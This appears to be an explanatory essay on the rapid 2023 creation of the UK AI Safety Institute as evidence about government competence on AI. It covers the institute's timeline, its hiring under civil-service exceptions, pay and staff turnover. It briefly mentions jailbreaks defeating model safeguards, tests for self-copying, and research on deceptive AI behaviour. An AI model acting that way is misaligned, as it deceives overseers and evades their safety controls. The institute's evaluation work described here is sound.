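# The rapid creation of the UK AI Safety Institute as evidence about government competence on AI

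## What is the government-incompetence prior, and why does a British AI unit bear on it?

The government-incompetence prior is the expectation, held before looking at a particular case, that governments will respond to a new technical risk slowly, ignorantly or not at all. It was common among rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities that worried about AI before most governments did. Rationalists gather around the website LessWrong and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, and try to reason better, often using probability. Effective altruists try to work out where money and effort do the most good, and many of them rank AI among the gravest risks. The quick founding of the UK AI Safety Institute in 2023 ran against the expectations of many people in both groups. Ministers took months to set up this government body, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities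 and has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025.

### Where the expectation came from

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, published in November 2017, offered a theory to support the low opinion of institutions. MIRI (2017), the AI safety organisation he co-founded, announced it as a work on "civilizational dysfunction and outperformance". Yudkowsky traces institutional failure to a few causes, which can make a society fail badly even if few of its people are foolish or malicious. The person who decides may gain nothing by deciding well. That person may also be unable to learn what others already know, or to tell which of five hundred people clamouring for attention is right. Or everyone may follow a bad pattern because nobody gains by being the only one to abandon it.

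His central example is babies who cannot absorb food and must be fed through a vein. The standard American fluid took its fat from soybean oil, and many of the babies developed liver damage. In one trial of babies whose livers were already damaged, 37% of those on soybean oil died or needed a transplant, compared with 9% of those on fish oil. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, did not approve the fish-oil version until 2018.

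Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and well-known rationalist blogger, retold the story in his 2021 Astral Codex Ten post *Adumbrations Of Aducanumab*, alongside an account of the FDA's conduct early in the COVID-19 pandemic. American laboratories had working tests before the virus reached the country. The FDA barred them from using the tests without its approval, set conditions that almost none could meet, and then approved an official kit with a defective component. By 1 March 2020, by Alexander's figures, South Korea had tested 65,000 people and the United States had run 459 tests.

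The corrections to the fish oil story spread less widely than the anger it caused. Alexander later conceded, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Drum On The Fish Oil Story*, that the delay had lasted five to ten years, not twenty as he first wrote, and that the one hospital allowed to use the fish oil did so with the FDA's permission, not through a loophole. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, which had recommended his essay in *The FDA Is Still Much Too Strict* (2021), added a note that the fuller account made the agency look better. Alexander held to his main charge, but it is narrower than "incompetence" suggests. He thinks the FDA's staff are very able and mostly carry out their mandate well. He blames the mandate, because approving a harmful drug causes a scandal and delaying a useful one for years does not.

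One of Yudkowsky's own main examples also looks weaker than it did. He had written that the Bank of Japan's tight money was costing the country trillions of dollars, and that Japanese output, which had been falling, grew by 2.3% once the bank changed course in 2013. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures and found that output had not been falling, apart from the drop in the Great Recession, and that the trend after 2013 looked much like the trend before. Barnett argued that the episode therefore could not show an amateur outdoing the experts, as Yudkowsky had claimed, but did not conclude that the old policy was right. Yudkowsky had himself warned careless readers, in *Living in an Inadequate World*, the fourth chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, that "you will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it."

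COVID-19 brought the theory closer to common experience. Many rationalists came to believe in 2020 that they had seen the pandemic coming while officials dithered. The evidence for that belief is weaker than the evidence that officials botched testing. *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?*, a post by a user called Yarrow on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, compares LessWrong's early posts with a timeline of public events. LessWrong's most prominent call to prepare appeared on 28 February 2020. The American public health agency had warned of severe disruption to daily life on 25 February, the same day that San Francisco declared an emergency. A commenter objected that Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, credits the rationalists with persuading him that Britain had to change its policy. Yarrow doubted that Cummings was a reliable witness. Another commenter replied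 that Cummings happened to read rationalist blogs, which is little evidence that the rationalists were ahead of anyone else.

### From the pandemic to AI

In 2020 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, applied the lessons of the COVID-19 pandemic to a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the world over years rather than days or weeks. (A common definition is that world output doubles over some four-year stretch before it first doubles in a single year.) Many people find this scenario more hopeful because society would have time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that a serious problem exists. Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered all of these opportunities and most institutions had wasted them. They had lived through SARS, an earlier and less contagious coronavirus, but did not apply its lessons to a virus with somewhat different properties.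 Western governments had at least a month's notice from China and mostly did not use it to stock protective equipment or build testing capacity. As late as March 2020 people were still dismissing the disease as a kind of flu. She concluded that unless institutions improved, it was unclear that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one.

The main objection to the analogy was that most institutions acted within about two months, between mid-January and mid-March, which is ruinously slow in a pandemic but might be fast enough for a technology that takes years to mature. The same critic had also argued that COVID-19 created unprecedented problems, such as a mask shortage in every country at once, but conceded most of that point when another reader listed failures on problems everyone had understood in advance. A later comment under the post noted that governments had generally reacted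 faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, so perhaps they improve with practice.

By the end of 2021, government incompetence had become a stock explanation for official inattention to AI. *Why don't governments seem to mind* (Gooen, 2021), an EA Forum post, asked why governments stayed silent when companies announced that they were building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Governments would not stay silent if a company announced a private nuclear arsenal. Gooen listed readers' answers, including that the companies were deluded, that "Governments are dramatically incompetent," and that AGI would arrive too gradually to give any single company much power. Gooen thought the answer about incompetence was partly true, but added that official inattention can change dramatically and quickly, particularly in the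 United States.

Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, put the argument most starkly. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) recalled telling effective altruists in early 2021 to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. His example was "gain-of-function" research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. By his account, only a handful of scientists had a stake in this research, governments often funded it, and a pandemic had just killed millions. He argued that if nobody could get it banned then, nobody was going to restrain AI, where enormous commercial interests oppose restrictions and the case for alarm is more abstract. He judged that by 2022 the effort had achieved "approximately nothing".

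Several readers thought that Soares had put competence on a single scale, though a government can be good at one thing and hopeless at another that looks easier. They pointed to the repair of the millennium bug, the tracking of asteroids and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War. A defender of Soares answered that AGI is harder than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have. The two sides were partly discussing different claims. Soares claims that governments will fall short of what AI demands, which could be true even if a government runs a testing body well. The government-incompetence prior, that governments will be slow, ignorant or absent, is easier to check, and a single prompt and expert response is evidence against it.

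The belief matters because it influences careers and funding. Somebody who wants to reduce the risk from AI can do technical research to make the systems themselves safe, or can work on policy, which helps only if some official can turn good advice into action. The less likely that is, the less useful even good advice becomes. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a post written late in the pandemic, concludes that AGI policy is "useless for the attempt to align AGI" unless governments become far more competent. (To align an AI is to make it pursue the aims its makers intend.) Soares's defender in the comments drew a milder conclusion, that people should prefer plans that still work if governments behave badly. If the prior is too pessimistic, people have put a good deal of effort into the wrong work. Barnett was making roughly that argument by the end of 2023.

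### Weighing one case against an expectation

How much should a single success count? Suppose a street lamp fails and a resident reports it to a town council she knows nothing about. Of the twenty councils in the county, four are prompt and the rest are slow. Those twenty are her reference class, the comparable cases she uses to form an expectation about this one. That expectation is her prior, which here is odds of 4 to 16, or 1 to 4, that the council is prompt.

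Two days later the lamp works. Say that a prompt council manages this 60% of the time and a slow one 15% of the time. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false, so here it is 60 divided by 15, which is 4. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, tells her what to do with it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Multiplying odds of 1 to 4 by 4 gives even odds, so her confidence that the council is prompt rises from 20% to 50%. That is a large change for one lamp, but it still leaves her undecided. Her neighbour compares the council only with those of similar wealthy towns, half of which are prompt, so the same lamp moves the neighbour from even odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. Their conclusions differ only because they chose different reference classes.

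Commenters replying to Gooen had the same disagreement. One grouped AGI with other ambitious technological promises that governments mostly ignore, such as colonies on Mars, private currencies meant to replace state money, and cheap fusion power. Another answered that governments do deal with the parts of those projects that already affect them, like rocket launches and tax evasion, and that only their neglect of pandemic preparedness looked like plain incompetence.

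State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do, as distinct from its willingness to decide it. If a council votes to switch off its street lamps at midnight to save money, the dark street is no evidence that its electricians are bad at their work. Likewise, Alexander's complaint about the FDA is largely about what the agency has been told to do. Soares's complaint about virus research mixes willingness and capacity, since the American government kept funding the work rather than trying and failing to stop it.

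Bayes' rule also explains why a success is more informative to a pessimist than another failure. When Krakovna was asked whether the pandemic had changed her view of the risk from AI, she called it a minor update, because the response had surprised her only mildly given how competent she already thought institutions were. The pessimistic view makes a competent response unlikely, so one has a likelihood ratio well away from 1 and can shift the odds a long way.

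### Four abilities

"Competence" is too coarse a word for this weighing, because the British case could be strong evidence about one ability and no evidence at all about another. Four are worth keeping apart:

- **Building expertise quickly.** Hiring, within a year or so, people whom the AI companies would gladly employ counts for it, and unfilled posts or a staff that has to take the companies' word on technical matters count against.
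- **Keeping access to models.** Regular testing of frontier models (the most capable general models of their time) before release counts for it, and access that companies grant late, in part or only once counts against.
- **Constraining developers.** A company that delays, changes or abandons a release because the government required it counts for this ability, and releases that go ahead over official objections at no cost to the company count against.
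- **Lasting through changes of government.** A body that keeps its staff, budget and purpose under new ministers counts for it, and one that closes, or survives in name while dropping its work, counts against.

The evidence for the prior is uneven across this list. The FDA is a counterexample on constraint, since its critics complain that it stops companies far too effectively. Pessimists have an economic argument about expertise. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that bringing a government up to the companies' technical level would be "very difficult", partly because the companies pay so much more. On whether government efforts last, one of Soares's readers recalled that $30 billion for pandemic preparedness had vanished from President Biden's spending plans as the bill went through Congress, though another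 thought that smaller sums had survived. None of these examples is a close parallel for access. The FDA sees a drug company's data because the company may not sell the drug otherwise, while a government without such a law for AI has to ask the company to let it examine a model.

Nearly all of this evidence is also American. One person who disagreed with Soares had worked on pandemic policy in Britain, and thought that policy there was easy to influence and that too few people were trying. If the two countries differ that much, a British success is stronger evidence about the British government than about the American one.

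## How did Britain set up an AI safety body in 2023, and how quickly?

The British government announced funding for a new AI unit, the Taskforce, on 24 April 2023, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute 192 days later, on 2 November. In between, it appointed a chair, changed the unit's purpose and hosted an international summit. Counting from March, when ministers first promised the unit, would add several weeks. The institute was the Taskforce under a new name, with the same chair and researchers.

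| Date in 2023 | Step | Days since the previous step | Days since 24 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Ministers commit an initial £100 million to the Foundation Model Taskforce | – | 0 |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 30 | 30 |
| 12 June | Sunak describes the £100 million as money for AI safety | 19 | 49 |
| 18 June | The government names Ian Hogarth as chair | 6 | 55 |
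| 7 September | The Taskforce publishes its first progress report and becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce | 81 | 136 |
| 26 October | Sunak announces an AI Safety Institute | 49 | 185 |
| 30 October | The Taskforce publishes its second progress report | 4 | 189 |
| 2 November | The Taskforce becomes the institute as the Bletchley Park summit ends | 3 | 192 |

### From building AI to testing it

The unit began as an industrial project. In December 2022 the AI Council, a committee of outside advisers, urged ministers to build national capability in foundation models, according to its paper *The UK foundation Models Opportunity* (2023). Foundation models are general-purpose AI systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that learn from very large collections of data. In March 2023 the UK government announced a task force to "advance UK sovereign capability" in them. The announcement, a paragraph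 in a long paper on foreign and security policy, did not mention safety. Some people hoped for a British rival to ChatGPT. Tech Monitor reported that Adrian Joseph, BT's chief data and AI officer, had told MPs that Britain was in an "AI arms race" and should invest in its own large language models.

Ministers kept this emphasis when they announced the money. According to the UK government's press release of 24 April, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the Taskforce would spend it on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers hoped for faster medical diagnoses, more teaching time and economic growth. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, did call safety and reliability the greatest capability Britain could develop, because the public and businesses would then trust AI enough to adopt it.

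On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the meeting, citing two people with knowledge of it. After a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his guests by asking about the risks and why they had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But the declaration became public only on 30 May, six days later. Sunak may have had early word of it, or the sources may have merged two conversations.

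Other evidence also places the turn around this meeting. The National (2023) quoted a joint statement in which Sunak and the three executives listed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled the executives telling him that the pace of development surprised even them.

Nineteen days later, in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Sunak now presented the same £100 million as money for AI safety. He said that with it Britain was dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government, and that the pioneers of AI were themselves warning of extreme risks. The next day, the New Statesman pointed out that in April the government had talked more about building models for economic growth than about safety, and that it still favoured light regulation. On 18 June ministers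 appointed Hogarth and told him to concentrate on safety research in the months before the autumn summit.

By 7 September the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a research team that could evaluate risk from the most advanced AI. None of its four progress reports mentions the public-service pilots. In November the government kept only the safety work in the institute and left the Taskforce's parent department to find public-sector uses for AI and strengthen British AI.

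Most of the change therefore happened in the 25 days between the Downing Street meeting and Hogarth's appointment. Revising its view of a technology this fast, after hearing from the people who build it, is not what one would expect from an incompetent government. But Sunak already had £100 million for a project that promised growth, so he did not have to win it for a testing body. Nobody can know whether the Treasury would have agreed as readily to a safety unit in April.

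### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model

British ministers took the UK Vaccine Taskforce as their model, although the pandemic had persuaded many rationalists that governments dither. The taskforce's job was to secure COVID-19 vaccines. In May 2020 it gained an outside chair, the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, who worked inside the business department and reported directly to the prime minister. In its *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020), the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, counted 267 million potential doses under contracts with an expected cost of £2.9 billion. Its head, Gareth Davies, said that government had "worked quickly and effectively" to secure them. The watchdog's later report, *The roll-out of the COVID-19 vaccine in England*, was also favourable. By the end of October 2021, 85% of adults had received two doses, though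 much of the credit for that belongs to the health service, which gave the injections.

Sunak's government copied the arrangement closely. Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual survey of AI since 2018, reported to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, and his staff worked inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Ministers promised him the Vaccine Taskforce's "agility and delegated authority" in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. They also required him to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models, which included an early stake in Anthropic, according to The New York Times.

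The Vaccine Taskforce's record was good evidence that an outsider with a direct line to the prime minister can spend money quickly and well, but much weaker evidence that the same arrangement would work on AI companies. Bingham could offer billions of pounds to firms that wanted customers, and a medicines regulator would then decide whether their products were fit to use. Hogarth had £100 million and wanted to examine the products of firms that did not need the money.

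Ministers had also chosen the Vaccine Taskforce as their model because it had turned out well, which is a selection effect. Other hurried pandemic programmes fared worse, and the buying of protective equipment became a scandal. In December 2020 the taskforce called for a permanent system for developing and supplying vaccines, but the government had disbanded the taskforce by the time the BMJ published the news report *Covid-19 taskforce called for a new national vaccine agency* (Wise, 2024).

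Hogarth had delegated authority, but the Frontier AI Taskforce stated in September that it followed the same rules as the rest of government. DSIT's most senior official answered for the Taskforce's spending, the Treasury applied its usual controls, and appointments had to comply with the department's policy on conflicts of interest. Hogarth did gain access to people who could settle a dispute between departments or release a good official from another job.

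Hogarth recruited Ollie Ilott as director. Ilott had led the Prime Minister's domestic private office and, in the first year of the pandemic, the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. This gave Hogarth, who joked that he was still learning to speak "civil service", a deputy who knew how government worked.

A few other people close to the Prime Minister each held several roles. TIME reported in 2024 that Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired a government research agency, helped to design the Taskforce. He then advised on its development until Hogarth arrived, represented Sunak in the preparations for the summit and became vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board. According to the Oxford Martin School's short biography *Henry de Zoete*, he led the work on both the summit and the institute as Sunak's AI adviser. Such a small group could make decisions quickly, but it also left the project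 heavily dependent on one prime minister.

The Taskforce saved more time by borrowing expertise. In September Hogarth announced partnerships with organisations that already did the work he needed. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release for signs that they could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Trail of Bits, a security firm, would study how AI might aid cyberattacks, and the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project came on loan to design tests of social effects. The Taskforce's second progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) listed 11 partners by 30 October, including Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems. By February 2024 the Taskforce had more than 20.

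10DS, Downing Street's existing data science team, worked with the Taskforce to give researchers the computing power they needed to start. For larger-scale computing, the government promised the institute priority access to a national network that would include Isambard-AI, a University of Bristol supercomputer with thousands of specialised chips. Isambard-AI did not yet exist in October 2023, and neither of Hogarth's 2024 reports mentions using it. It therefore did not speed up the work in 2023, although the promise of access may have helped with recruitment.

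### What ministers founded at Bletchley Park

Sunak gave his reasons for a permanent body a week before the summit, in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He said that the companies were the only ones testing their own systems, that competition gave them reason to hurry, and that only a government could properly assess the risks to national security. He declined to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood.

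The summit opened on 1 November at Bletchley Park. Hogarth later reported that 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of AI. Leading companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. On the second day ministers launched the institute. Its first task, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, was to prepare tests for the powerful models that companies expected to release in 2024.

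The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe and takes no responsibility for release decisions. In July 2023, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had described a stronger role for government in *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* In his scenario, a company wants to release a model and the government agrees only if its own experts can test it for a particular misuse. Ministers adopted the testing but chose not to make release conditional on it, so the events of 2023 are not evidence that the British state would have failed to constrain developers had it tried.

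The government also tried to make the institute outlast the summit. It promised to match the Taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The Vaccine Taskforce never received such a commitment. But ministers had created the institute through a policy paper rather than a law, so later ministers could abolish it without legislation.

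### What Hogarth promised and what he reported

Hogarth's reports, two in the autumn of 2023 and two in the first half of 2024, are the main record of what the body delivered, but they are its own accounts. He compared them to a start-up's updates to its investors, and they have the same cheerful tone. In the first, he quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as saying of AI that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth wanted to prove him wrong, and chose as his measure the combined years of experience that his researchers had at the frontier of AI.

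The team had 3 years of combined experience when Hogarth arrived in June, all of it from one person. He reported 50 years in September, when he said he planned to enlarge the team by another factor of ten, and 150 in October. The third report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth 2024), gave a total of 168, so by his own measure growth nearly stopped between November and January. This was partly due to turnover. The AI researcher David Krueger returned to academic work after helping to set up the Taskforce for six months. Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social harms of AI whose arrival Hogarth had announced in October, also stepped back. In May 2024 Hogarth counted more than 30 technical researchers but gave no figure for their experience.

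The research on frontier risks that Hogarth promised in September met its first deadline, the summit. In October he announced ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress, and in February he reported that the summit had opened with them.

Tests of the companies' newest models took longer. Hogarth wrote in February 2024 that such testing had begun. In May, in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), he said that the institute had tested a frontier model before its release. He also announced the institute's first published results, about eleven months after he arrived. These came from models already on the market, and showed that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules, could defeat their safeguards. Hogarth summarized the year as "First, we built state capacity" and "now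 we ship". The institute also released Inspect, its testing software, for free.

That is a respectable record for a new body, but the reports omit how much of the £100 million the Taskforce had spent, which an auditor would ask for first. They also don't explain what went wrong along the way. In May, Hogarth left readers "to speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome". TIME has confirmed part of the record, establishing from its own sources and the companies' documents that by January 2025 the institute had tested at least three frontier models before their public launch.

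### Was it too fast?

The sharpest early criticism came from Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar at the University of Bristol, the day after Hogarth's appointment. In *What's the rush*, he asked what the Taskforce was for, since ministers had promised British AI capability and pilots in public services in April but were promising safety research by June, and he questioned whether £100 million could pay for both. He could find no open competition for the post of chair, and he objected that Hogarth was inviting people to join a project of this size through a Google form posted on Twitter. He feared breaches of the rules on public contracts, subsidies and recruitment, and thought that existing regulators, who were short of money, had a better claim to some of the funds.

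He was right that the purpose was muddled, as the government's own documents clearly show, and ministers resolved this only in November. His legal worries were predictions, and he did not allege that anyone had broken a rule. Hogarth's assurance in September that the Taskforce followed the normal controls answers part of the complaint, though he was in charge of the Taskforce himself.

Sanchez-Graells thought the hurry was political. In his view, Sunak wanted to campaign for re-election as a world leader in AI safety and had set an arbitrary deadline by calling a summit for the autumn. The dates are consistent with this, since the Taskforce published its second report two days before the summit opened and became the institute on the day it closed. If the deadline largely explains the speed, the episode shows what British officials can do when a prime minister wants something by a fixed date,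 but is much weaker evidence of how they would handle a risk that nobody in Downing Street was interested in.

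## How did it hire technical staff that AI companies wanted?

The institute paid its technical staff far more than most civil servants earn, but far less than AI companies offered. It also appointed many of them on short contracts, without the open competition that British law normally requires. Its technical staff grew from about 30 researchers in Hogarth's first year to over 100 people by June 2026.

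### The obstacle

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the civil service to choose staff on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces this duty. A department must advertise the post, state how it will judge candidates at each stage and keep a record of the results. The Civil Service Commission (2025) treats a failure to assess people by the advertised criteria as a serious breach.

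According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the AI specialists the institute wanted normally go from application to starting work in one week.

Pay was the other difficulty. The median civil servant earned £35,680 in 2024–25, while software engineers at OpenAI started on about $238,000 and could earn up to $1.34 million, according to Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025), which cites the Financial Times. In October 2023 Hogarth said the hardest challenge he had faced was persuading leading researchers to join the government. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report, adding that the companies offered prestige and a better chance to learn as well.

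### How the first recruits arrived

The Commission says it began working with the institute in 2024, but Hogarth already had 23 technical researchers by 5 February of that year. Nearly all of them must have been hired in other ways, which in 2023 were improvised.

Donelan, the Technology Secretary, personally recruited the first researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who paused his PhD in April 2023 to join a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants. In July he and Hogarth began hiring others for the Frontier AI Taskforce. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford, and Krueger came from Cambridge. The Taskforce also borrowed staff from its partner organisations and hired people who had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and small AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety.

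Anyone else could fill in an online form or answer an advert on LinkedIn. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* quoted one such advert, for a senior research engineer, which asked for people who "care deeply about the societal impacts" of their work. By early 2024 the AI Safety Institute was also advertising technical posts on Civil Service Jobs, the government's ordinary recruitment site, so some early recruits may have come through normal competitions.

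Hogarth's reports do not give the legal basis for the appointments of 2023, but the rules suggest that they were made under the exception for temporary appointments, one of ten exceptions to open competition that the Civil Service Commission recognises. The Commission's *Exceptions* page explains that a department can usually apply this exception itself for up to two years, provided that the post pays less than a director's salary. The institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, disclosed 16 appointments by exception in July and August 2024 in its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. It wrote that many recent appointments by exception were short-term technical staff for the institute, with skills the civil service did not have.

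The Commission was largely satisfied when it reviewed the recruitment exceptions that departments across government granted themselves in those two months. Sanchez-Graells had feared in June 2023 that the Taskforce would break the recruitment rules, but a department that applies an exception correctly does not break them. The Commission also audited DSIT's recruitment in 2024–25 and rated it "fair", the second-best of four grades.

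### Class Approvals

Departments can use the exception without the Commission's advance approval only for salaries up to a director's. Above that they need approval, even for a junior job. The institute's 2026 advert for a director offered a salary starting at £100,000, and its first adverts, in November 2023, offered between £85,000 and £135,000, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Hiring a good engineer could therefore require the same approval as hiring a senior official.

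A department normally had to find its candidate before it could ask the Commission for approval, and a candidate with an offer from an AI company had little reason to wait. The problem was this delay rather than the risk of refusal. In 2024–25 the Commission considered 126 requests from across government for new appointments at this level. It approved 114 as submitted and 12 in part, and refused none.

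Section 12 of the 2010 Act allows the Commission to exempt appointments from open competition where the needs of the civil service justify it. In 2024 DSIT made a business case for such an exemption, arguing that the team's goal was urgent and that the skills it needed could not be found across government. DSIT and the Commission then worked out a pilot of "Class Approvals", in which the Commission agrees to a set number of appointments of a certain kind before anybody knows who will fill them. The institute can then make an offer to whoever passes its interviews, without asking for permission again.

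The Commission attached conditions that restrict the types of role and require the institute to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews. DSIT must report the appointments regularly, and the Commission publishes most of the names. Once it was confident that the institute was keeping to the terms, the Commission expanded the pilot and allowed DSIT to make more exceptions. It has since used the approach with other organisations.

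The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 33 people on directors' pay for the half-year from April 2025. Fifteen of them joined the institute on temporary 24-month appointments, including research engineers, software engineers, a head of alignment and a chief information security officer. The other 18 were all on loan from other employers, so the institute was the only body on the list that used this freedom to hire people outright in those months.

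Outside praise for the scheme is weaker evidence than it seems. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite lower salaries, but the evidence it links to is the Commission's own article. That article is a regulator's account of its own success, and it doesn't give the institute's current hiring time. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page currently lists one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews for technical applicants, which would be hard to fit into a week.

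Even so, the episode counts somewhat against the assumption that government is incompetent. The Commission, which exists to defend open competition, found a way to allow an unusual request under existing law and then passed the method on. The tradeoff is that the appointments are temporary, and the department has to return to the Commission to keep anyone on these terms beyond two years.

### Pay, passports and vetting

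The institute (AISI) kept the civil service pay scales and added an allowance on top. In one advert, for a technical programme manager, the lowest level had a base salary of £42,495, a normal civil service figure, plus a "technical talent allowance" of £42,505–£52,505, for a total of £85,000–£95,000. The highest level in the advert paid a total of £125,000–£135,000.

The New York Times reported in May 2026 that staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000). That is less than the starting pay quoted for an engineer at OpenAI. The newspaper also reported that many of these staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages to do what some called a "tour of duty".

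The government was willing to pay much more for its most senior scientist. The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advert of June 2026 offered £230,000–£240,000. Its *Director AISI* advert, published at the same time, offered £100,000–£162,500 and described the two as equal co-leaders. The Chief Research Officer would therefore earn at least £67,500 more than the Director.

Nationality rules were also looser for technical staff. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for these roles and sponsor their visas, while its policy and operations staff must meet the usual civil service rules. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads one of its testing teams, went there after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Security vetting is harder to relax. The two more common levels of clearance usually require at least two years' recent residence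 in Britain and the highest usually requires ten, although some roles need no clearance. A new arrival can presumably start testing models well before being cleared to see secret intelligence about the threats those models might worsen.

### Who came, and who left

The best-known recruit was Geoffrey Irving. He had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and is known for "debate", a proposal for supervising very capable AI by having two systems argue in front of a human judge. When Hogarth and Rajkumar began hiring in July 2023, a candidate told them that they might get some good people but doubted they would ever get someone like Irving. Seven months later, Hogarth announced that Irving had joined as a research director. The first reason Irving gave in *Why I joined AISI* was that coordination on AI was important and short of resources.

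Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, joined in October 2023 and later became chief technology officer. Perrigo (2024) reported in a TIME profile, *Jade Leung*, that she took a big pay cut. Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford who had collaborated with DeepMind since its early days, joined as a research director alongside Irving.

| Date | Technical staff | All staff | Source |
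|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | – | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| February 2024 | 23 | – | Hogarth |
| May 2024 | over 30 | – | AI Security Institute |
| June 2026 | over 100 | about 200 | AI Security Institute |

These are the government's own figures, and the early ones count only researchers. But by these figures, the institute met the test of hiring, within about a year, people whom AI companies would gladly employ. In January 2025, TIME wrote that the institute had "poached" big-name researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Class Approvals may well explain much of the institute's later growth from about 30 people to more than 100.

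Keeping senior people has been harder. In February 2024 Hogarth invited researchers to apply to work with Summerfield, Irving, Leung and Gal. The institute now lists Irving as its former chief scientist and Gal as a former research director. Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She remained at the institute as vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

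The directorship has also changed hands. Ollie Ilott, the first director, rose within the civil service. In August, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that he would run a new AI unit at the centre of government, separate from the 2023 Taskforce. Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, served as interim director. By the end of November the institute had two directors, Nate Burnikell and Henry de Zoete, who had been Sunak's AI adviser when the institute began. Both signed a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

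Ilott and Leung still advise or work for the government, so it still benefits from their experience. Matt Clifford's move is more troubling. He helped design the Taskforce, though he was never on the institute's research staff. In 2026 he took a job with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, while intending to remain chair of ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that the Anthropic job was a global lobbying role and that holding both posts created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked the AI minister what assessment officials had made before agreeing to the arrangement, and whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by recusal from particular decisions.

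Onwurah's complaint concerned ARIA's independence, and she did not allege that Clifford had passed on any information. But his move shows a risk of hiring from a small field with a few rich employers. In 2023 the Taskforce promised that the standard rules on officials' later jobs would apply to its appointees. Those rules matter more for a body that depends on the companies' goodwill, since its staff may negotiate with a company one year and work for it the next.

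### Why did the Incubator for AI struggle?

The British government unintentionally created something close to a controlled comparison for the institute's hiring. In November 2023, the month the institute began, the government also launched the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a team of engineers who build AI tools for the civil service. One tool searches and summarises official documents, and another sorts replies to public consultations. In February 2024 Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, promised that i.AI would have 70 staff.

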